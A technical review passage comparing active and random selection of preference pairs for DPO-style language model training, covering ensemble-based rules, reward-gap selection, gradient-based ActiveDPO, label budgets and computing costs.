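DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either new rule than with 60,000 chosen at random, by best of four, or by any of the three older rules. The new rules therefore needed at most a sixth as many comparisons. As on Gemini Nano, part of this difference may come from random selection leveling off at a lower score.

Reward models improved more slowly. They needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match models trained on a full dataset of 60,000 without active selection.

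The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO, which optimizes the win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO, which averages log-probability over a response's length and needs no reference model. The table shows average gains on the same four benchmarks.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
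| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Qwen pairing | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

With enough labels, random selection did almost as well as the new rules. With SimPO, it finished 0.015 behind double reverse Thompson sampling, a gap equal to the standard deviation between seeds. With IPO, it matched DeltaUCB. The new rules, however, reached their best results with far fewer comparisons. Infomax's result with IPO comes from a model that could no longer solve any GSM8K problems.

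Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the average for random selection more than switching to a new selection rule did, but most of that increase came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, double reverse Thompson sampling with DPO did better than random selection with SimPO.

### How much depends on the setup

The gain for reward models is less certain than it looks in the main table. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 ensemble settings for each active rule and chose the best by results on the same benchmarks, while random selection has no ensemble to tune. When they repeated the new rules with five seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 from random selection's single run. The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO, which would explain some of the drop. DeltaUCB did beat random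 selection by 0.023 to 0.061 on all four prompt collections, so a small advantage is plausible.

The evidence for a gain after DPO is much stronger. The five-seed averages were 0.114 and 0.101, lower than those in the main table but still more than twice the 0.046 for random selection.

#### A very uneven pool

Large quality gaps are easy to find in a pool whose models range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. When double reverse Thompson sampling could choose only among the 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters, the gain after DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the 15 smallest it was 0.073, and with the five largest and five smallest it was 0.090. Those ten models gave a larger gain than either set of 15, so the range of quality matters more than the number of models.

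Others have found the same limit. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a family of open models, reports no gain from trying to improve an older preference dataset with responses from stronger models, probably because the preferred and rejected responses were both too good. Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu 3 8B to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse. A project that draws all its responses from one strong model, as online training does, will therefore probably gain much less from these rules.

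#### Whether the ensemble's uncertainty matters

The new rules combine a prediction of which responses are good with an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. Setting β to zero would remove the uncertainty estimate and pair the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Melikidze and colleagues tested only β values of 1 and 2, so their results don't show whether the uncertainty estimate contributed. The good results of "best and worst", which uses the judge's scores without an uncertainty estimate, suggest that most of the gain comes from the quality gap between the paired responses. Infomax, the rule that depends most on uncertainty, was among the worst for DPO.

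A large predicted gap also makes the label easy to guess. In the example with four responses, the average scores of A and D differ by 3.5 points, which gives A a 97% chance of being preferred. The ensemble could probably label many such pairs itself, as in Singhal and colleagues' AERO. Using the ensemble's labels would be a natural baseline for DeltaUCB, because it might save more human labeling than choosing the right pairs for people to label.

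#### Generation cost and human labels

Generating thirty responses to each UltraFeedback prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, while running the ensemble and selection took 32. Scoring all the responses with the judge took another 600, but scoring only the two selected for each prompt would take about 40.

The new rules make sense if labels are expensive. Suppose 10,000 selected comparisons replace 60,000 random ones. Generating thirty responses to each of 10,000 prompts takes about 100 GPU-hours, and generating two responses to each of 60,000 prompts takes about 40. The extra 60 GPU-hours save 50,000 labels, or more than 4,000 hours of human work at five minutes per label. A machine judge could produce those labels in about 33 GPU-hours, so selection would use more computation than it saved.

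No person labeled any of the comparisons, so the reduction in human labeling is hypothetical. The judge agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in a test on AlpacaEval data. It is one of the thirty models in the pool, so it sometimes scores its own responses. People might agree with it more often on the pairs that the new rules choose, because a response that scores 4.7 is usually easy to tell from one that scores 2. They would probably agree with it less often on the close pairs from double Thompson sampling, which could widen the difference between the rules.

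## Active and random selection in direct preference optimization

Pairs with a large quality gap made good DPO data when thirty models supplied the responses. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, had also looked for large gaps, but the model being trained wrote both responses, and they measured the gap with its implicit reward. Their method beat random selection, but Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a version of it on newer models and found no consistent gain.

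### Choosing pairs by the gap in implicit reward

The method of Muldrew and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes two responses to each of a few thousand random prompts.
2. The selection rule ranks the pairs by |r(x, y) − r(x, y′)|, where r is the implicit reward.
3. GPT-4 labels the 128 pairs with the largest gaps.
4. The model goes back to its starting weights and trains with DPO on all the labels so far.

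Another version first ranks the prompts by the entropy of the model's answers, which it estimates from eight sampled responses y₁ to y₈:

entropy ≈ −(1/8) × the sum of log π(yₙ | x).

For Reddit posts, this version keeps the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy out of 8,192, then applies the gap rule. It must generate about 65,000 responses to choose 128 pairs, or 512 for each label. The entropy estimate sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, so it also favors prompts with long answers. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer contributes about 14 to the estimate and a 100-token answer contributes about 69.

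The gap rule is meant to find pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly. DPO multiplies each comparison's gradient by

weight = sigmoid(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)).

With a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.05 if correctly. With no gap, it is 0.5.

Nobody knows before labeling which confident predictions are wrong. If the model is right on a fraction a of the pairs with a gap of 3, their average weight is about 0.95 − 0.9a, which is above 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half of them. The same condition holds for a gap of any size. Pairs with large gaps may still cause larger updates, because their responses often differ more.

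### Gains on film reviews and summaries

Muldrew and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model completed film reviews in a positive tone, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results. It compared the reviews with the starting model's reviews and the summaries with human ones. The table shows average win rates over nine random seeds, with standard errors of about 1 point.

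| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The gap rule raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points. On reviews, selecting by entropy and then by gap did as well as random selection with a third fewer labels (512 instead of 768). Because entropy didn't help consistently and takes extra computation, Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone.

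The methods did about equally well after the first 128 labels. Before any training, the model is identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the gap rule cannot rank the comparisons.

### Large gaps or small gaps

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons, then had it write eight responses to each new prompt and used a reward model as the labeler. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps worked best, followed by random pairs, then those with the largest gaps. Over three rounds of labeling, the model trained on small gaps kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs eventually got worse.

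Their model agreed with the labeler on 63% of the pairs with the largest gap for each prompt, compared with 55% of those with the smallest. Because it was right more often than wrong even on the large-gap pairs, the formula above gives those pairs an average weight below 0.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to its very small number of labels and to starting from a model with no preference training.

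*ActiveDPO* also tested the gap rule. It did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. The paper suggests that large gaps reveal mistakes early on, when the implicit reward is inaccurate. Later, the model already ranks most of these pairs correctly and learns little from their labels.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* uses the model's own predictions as labels when the model is very confident, so it doesn't ask people to label the pairs that the gap rule would send to them. *CoAct* (2026) describes the rule of Muldrew and colleagues as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is the opposite of what it does. Papers that compare their methods with this rule may therefore be testing opposite versions of it.

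### Random selection with newer models

Oh and colleagues tested selection by entropy followed by the largest reward gap. They used Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote new responses throughout training. The three datasets covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples each. The judges were a small DeBERTa reward model, the larger reward models Beaver and Skywork, and three versions of GPT-5. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model to the starting model. To check general ability, they also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

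They report 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, with three random seeds each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows some of the most informative results, with changes in ability given in percentage points.

| Model, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
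|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

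Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need little steering and that their new responses are already varied enough for them to learn well from random pairs. The number of labels may be another reason. Oh and colleagues' training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, and they report only the final results. Muldrew and colleagues found the largest gain with 256 labels, and on film reviews the gap rule's lead had shrunk from 6 points to 2 by 768 labels. Results measured only after 10,000 labels would not show an early advantage of this kind.

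Online training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Muldrew and colleagues also ran a small test in which they took one training step on each new batch without resetting the model. The gap rule clearly beat random selection on film reviews in that test.

#### Collapse in Gemma-2B

Active selection had its clearest benefit on the harmlessness data, where it preserved Gemma-2B's general ability. With random selection and Beaver as the judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. This would happen if one of the three runs lost almost 30 points and the other two lost almost nothing. If each run has a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all three will avoid collapse about 30% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that active selection prevents it.

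The other results are mixed. Average losses exceeded 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, active selection caused Llama-3.2-3B to collapse, but random selection did not. Neither method caused a collapse with a GPT-5 judge.

Smaller updates could explain both the lower win rates and the protection from collapse. If the model already ranks most large-gap pairs correctly, their weights are low and training changes the model less. Oh et al. did not measure this.

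A model's win rate can also rise as its responses collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Using the same reward model as labeler and judge, as several of the ensemble experiments did, could leave such a failure undetected unless general ability is also tested.

#### What the test says about ensembles

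Oh and colleagues tested one selection rule, which doesn't use an ensemble, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They call it uncertainty-based, but its last step picks the pairs that the model ranks most confidently. A single model's reward gap also can't show whether other models trained on the same labels would agree. In pair B of the first worked example, two ensemble members gave the first response a 90% chance of being preferred and two gave it a 10% chance. Each member's reward gap would be the same size, so looking at only one wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

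The results therefore don't contradict the gains from ensembles during online training, but they show that random pairs of new responses are a strong baseline that an ensemble also has to beat.

### Selecting with the trained model's gradients

*ActiveDPO* (presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) replaces the reward gap with a measure of how much a pair differs from those already chosen. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards with respect to the model's weights. The rule picks the pair with the largest

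√(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs chosen so far.

This score has the same form as the width of a confidence interval for a linear reward head, but it uses gradients instead of fixed features, so it can account for changes throughout the model. The rule updates V after every choice, including within a batch, so near-copies of a chosen pair score lower.

The two rules favor nearly opposite pairs when the weights have changed only slightly. If training has changed the weights by a small amount Δ, the reward gap is approximately |Δ · g|. Δ comes from the gradients of earlier comparisons, so the gap rule favors pairs that differ in ways the model has already learned about, while *ActiveDPO* favors pairs that differ in new ways.

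In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs, and the rule picks 50 of these pairs for labeling. The experiments used Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. For all three models and both tasks, training on the pairs picked by the rule led to responses with higher average rewards than training on random pairs. According to the paper, selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models.

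| | *ActiveDPO* | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Pairs with new gradient directions | High entropy, then a large reward gap |
| Models | 2 to 7 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Labels | 50 per round | About 10,000 per run |
| Judges | Two DeBERTa reward models | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
| Check on general ability | No | Yes |

The models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain the different results. The selection rules and numbers of labels are more plausible reasons. The judge may matter too. For long answers, *ActiveDPO* both labeled pairs and measured rewards with the DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues chose as their weak judge. In their experiments, models could reach very high win rates with this judge while losing general ability. Some of the higher rewards could therefore come from exploiting the judge's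 errors. A test with a stronger judge would help settle this.

### The computing cost of selection

In Oh and colleagues' tests on one Nvidia H200 GPU, each cycle of labeling and training took 180.93 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. Active selection takes longer because it generates more candidates and computes their entropies and reward gaps.

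Whether the extra computing time matters depends on who provides the labels. The paper's settings imply a run of about 156 cycles, which would take an extra 7.5 GPU-hours. At five minutes per label, people would need 833 hours to provide 10,000 labels. A rule that saved 1% of those labels would save about 8.3 hours of their time, more than the computing time it added. However, the tested rule did not reliably save labels, and a reward model labels pairs so quickly that there is little time to save.

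*ActiveDPO* needs more computation per candidate because computing gradients requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. It computes them only for a LoRA adapter, but with Llama-2-7B this is still 70 to 140 million numbers per response, or roughly a terabyte for 3,000 responses. A random projection cuts each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients, which reduces the total to about 100 megabytes. Using fewer numbers per gradient hurt performance, and using more did not help.

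### One model's responses and a mixed pool

Choosing pairs with large predicted gaps worked better when the responses came from thirty models, probably because responses from one model differ much less in quality, so a large predicted gap between them is more often a mistake.

Suppose predictions of a response's quality have a typical error of 0.5 points on a five-point scale. In a mixed pool, true quality might vary by 1.2 points (one standard deviation), and among one model's responses by 0.3. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, then

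expected true gap = predicted gap × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When the predicted gap is 2 points, the expected true gap is 1.7 points in the mixed pool but 0.5 points with one model. The same rule therefore selects pairs that really differ in the mixed pool, but with one model it selects pairs whose predicted gap is mostly error.

The results of Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. Even when they took the largest of 28 predicted gaps for each prompt, the labeler preferred the response with the lower implicit reward 37% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the pool but kept the method. When only the 15 largest models supplied responses, almost all of the gain from double reverse Thompson sampling disappeared. They did not test random selection on this smaller pool, so the method might still have outperformed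 it there.

The two approaches also measure the gap differently. In the thirty-model experiment, the ensemble's heads started from random weights and learned from the new labels, but their frozen backbone came from an existing reward model, so its features already reflected preferences. The implicit reward has no such backbone. A better reward model might find useful gaps even among one model's responses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying the thirty-model selection rules, with the same ensemble, to thirty responses from a single model.
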